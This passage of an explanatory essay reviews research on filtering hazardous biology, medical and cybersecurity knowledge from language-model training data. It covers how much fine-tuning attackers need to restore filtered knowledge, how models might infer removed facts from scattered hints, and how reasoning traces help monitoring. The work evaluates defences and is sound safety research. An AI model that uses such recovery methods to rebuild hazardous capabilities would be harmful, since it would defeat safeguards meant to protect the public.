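Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same to a model trained on everything and then treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal features for the unwanted subject. For models with 1.8 billion weights, matching the unfiltered model took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

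The figure for document filtering is much weaker than the tenfold advantage over later safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two groups used different subjects, and one measured recovery by text prediction while the other used exam questions.

Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. However, whichever safeguard they had, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the hazardous knowledge, measured as a share of their pretraining computation. The total computation needed for fine-tuning may still have risen, as it did for the protein models, because pretraining grew so much. But the computation an attacker needs still grows more slowly than the developer's.

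Token filtering did not make it harder to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, token-filtered models refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary requests, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a token-filtered model mainly learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject, but token-filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and block the other.

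### What the classifier misses

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels and then trained models with up to 521 million weights. A small increase in errors greatly reduced the slowdown, and further errors had less effect.

The proposed remedy is to remove any text that looks even slightly medical. This discards a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. At the sizes tested, the more aggressive filters still made the models worse at everything, so the remedy depends on spare computation.

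Scale can also make a constant error rate more harmful. Suppose one document in 100,000 is hazardous and a filter finds 98% of hazardous documents, as the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* did on the paper's test set. A corpus of 400 million documents contains 4,000 hazardous ones, and the filter misses 80. In a corpus a hundred times larger, it misses 8,000. A larger model may learn more from each document the filter misses. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models cope better with junk, and the same ability could help them learn from a few informative documents among billions of irrelevant ones.

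Rathi and Radford therefore raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to some size, then less effective as larger models learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses. They did not see this in their own models.

### Containing knowledge instead of removing it

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* that steers unwanted knowledge into dedicated weights, is meant to tolerate such misses. It splits the model's weights into a small group θ_forget and a large group θ_retain. Training then depends on the label:

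1. For documents that are clearly on the unwanted subject, the whole model makes predictions, but training changes only θ_forget.
2. For documents that are clearly harmless, training sets θ_forget to zero while the model makes predictions, so θ_retain learns to work alone.
3. For uncertain documents, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero.

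A hazardous document that the classifier missed may fall into the uncertain group, but it still tends to change mainly θ_forget, which already contains features for its subject. The researchers checked this by measuring how much each kind of document would change the two groups of parameters.

The researchers first tested SGTM by training a model with 64 million weights on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In each layer, θ_forget consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. They then deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When even a few Spanish stories slipped through, the model's Spanish improved quickly with ordinary filtering and more slowly with SGTM. However, the model's English was worse with SGTM than with filtering.

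The amount of Spanish that leaked into θ_retain fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, since the worry is that larger models would leak more. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and English and Spanish are much easier to separate than vaccine research and weapons research.

A harder test used English Wikipedia, a model with 254 million weights and biology as the unwanted subject. It compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

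The knowledge was as hard to restore after SGTM as after strict filtering. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. SGTM's advantage over strict filtering is that the developer gives up less of the model's useful knowledge.

### Facts that no document states

A filter with perfect labels would still leave text from which a model might infer the missing facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a 2024 demonstration of this kind of inference by Treutlein and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on examples that each revealed only part of a hidden concept. For instance, one document might give an unnamed city's distance from Madrid, and another its distance from Berlin. The models inferred the concept and used it in new tasks.

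Suppose a filter removes a fact that is one of 1,000 possibilities, and each hint about it rules out half of those that remain. Ten independent hints would be enough to identify the fact, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the corpus contained 1,000 such hints and the filter caught 98% of them, 20 would be left, twice as many as needed. A real filter would probably catch fewer, because each hint looks harmless on its own.

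The calculation assumes that the model combines hints perfectly, which real models don't do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each model learned facts about invented chatbots and then saw examples of how a chatbot behaved. GPT-4o could sometimes infer which chatbot had produced the examples, but only for some behaviours, and GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. This fits the worry that stronger models will fill more of the gaps that filtering leaves, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

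None of these experiments filtered a subject out of a model's training data and then checked whether the model could reconstruct it. Some gaps should be harder to fill than others, since general science does not imply a supplier's name or a setting found by trial and error.

Rathi and Radford see an advantage in forcing a model to reason its way to a hazardous answer, because the long trail of reasoning gives a monitoring system more to detect than a single recalled fact. But this works only if the model writes its reasoning down and the developer can read it, so it doesn't help with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

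### What developers have reported

Rathi and Radford say that most frontier developers use at least basic filtering for safety. Few have published measurements of its effect. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. The quoted passage gives no measure of the effect.

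Anthropic did publish one. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. On multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a reduction of 33%, because guessing among four answers already gives 25%:

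(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The filter thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since no filter can remove the ability to guess. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and both scores have a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. The same formula gives a 46% reduction for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* on the full set of biology questions.

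Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of harmless abilities at the filtering threshold they chose. They describe the model only as medium-sized, so the result doesn't show how the effects of filtering change as models grow. They also left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

Their comparison of classifiers suggests that accuracy on test documents may not predict how a filter affects a trained model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the best of six methods at sorting artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

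Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later gave a less favourable account on X. He wrote that filtering out only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect. Broader filters had mixed results, and he expected that an effective one would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

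A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that Wei had left out important details: how thorough the filter was, whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether harmless biology text had replaced the documents removed. The researcher said that in *Deep Ignorance*, such replacement prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. Wei's post is evidence that Anthropic was dissatisfied with filtering, but without these details it can't show how well a better filter would work.

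### Moonshot's comparison on a large model

The largest published comparison of a model with and without data removal concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and a plan to release its weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It kept general coding tasks.

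*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports an internal Moonshot test in which the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It was given the source code, a short hint, and three attempts at each flaw. A version trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the version meant for release.

The size of the effect again depends on the measure. The share of tasks solved fell by about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The model could still carry out most of the attacks, and it was substantially better at them than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

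This did not test filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier mentions removal only from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a late phase that uses selected data. The original pretraining had probably already taught the model a good deal about security. Hacking is also harder to isolate than virology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Maier reports that hacking ability grew with broad training on code, without any deliberate attempt to teach it.

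Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, but did not claim to have made the model harmless. This standard is relative, like the compute slowdown, so the hacking ability it permits rises whenever the frontier does, even if defenders of old software have not caught up.

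### A change of view by one of the filter's advocates

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, became more pessimistic about filtering as models improved. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and he now stresses that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities improve.

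He also withdraws his 2025 argument that a model adds little for someone who can already search for the information. He says he was thinking too much about that summer's chatbots when he made it. As a counterexample, he notes that he knows how to code, yet teams of AI agents speed up his experiments enormously.

Commenters disagreed with O'Brien for different reasons. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, having seen little about it from open-weight developers. O'Brien had cited Moonshot as a company whose reported results looked weaker than the headlines about curbed hacking ability suggested. Another commenter had become more optimistic about filtering. In an earlier discussion on the same page, a third argued that a model could rebuild a forbidden subject from general science if the user described the goal without naming it. On this view, the only complete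 defence would be to remove the general science too, or the ability to reason about it.

That argument is strongest for a model much more capable than any in the public filtering experiments. It also relies on reconstruction being all or nothing. If a model needed weeks of experiments to recover a missing detail, the filter would still obstruct an attacker who has no laboratory, even if a perfect reasoner could eventually recover the detail.

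### The distance to frontier models

The largest filtered model in Rathi and Radford's study had 1.8 billion weights, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which is about 1,600 times as many as Rathi and Radford's model and 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the gap, because Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but that is still about 58 and 15 times as many.

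Trends among small models can reverse over much smaller increases in size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examined a filter that keeps educational web pages and found that some of its effects at 240 million weights reversed at a billion, particularly on tasks that require judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its benefit for science questions was steadier, at 2.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. Because the filter selects for quality and does not remove a subject, the result is a reason to extrapolate cautiously, but it is not evidence that hazard filters fail at scale.

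A convincing test would apply one filter to models of several sizes, up to ones that can reason through long problems. At each size, it would measure the absolute score on open-ended questions and the absolute effort needed to recover the filtered knowledge, both with and without time to reason. Large developers have the computing power for this. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that they "could absolutely do this" but disclose so little about pretraining that nobody outside knows whether they have.
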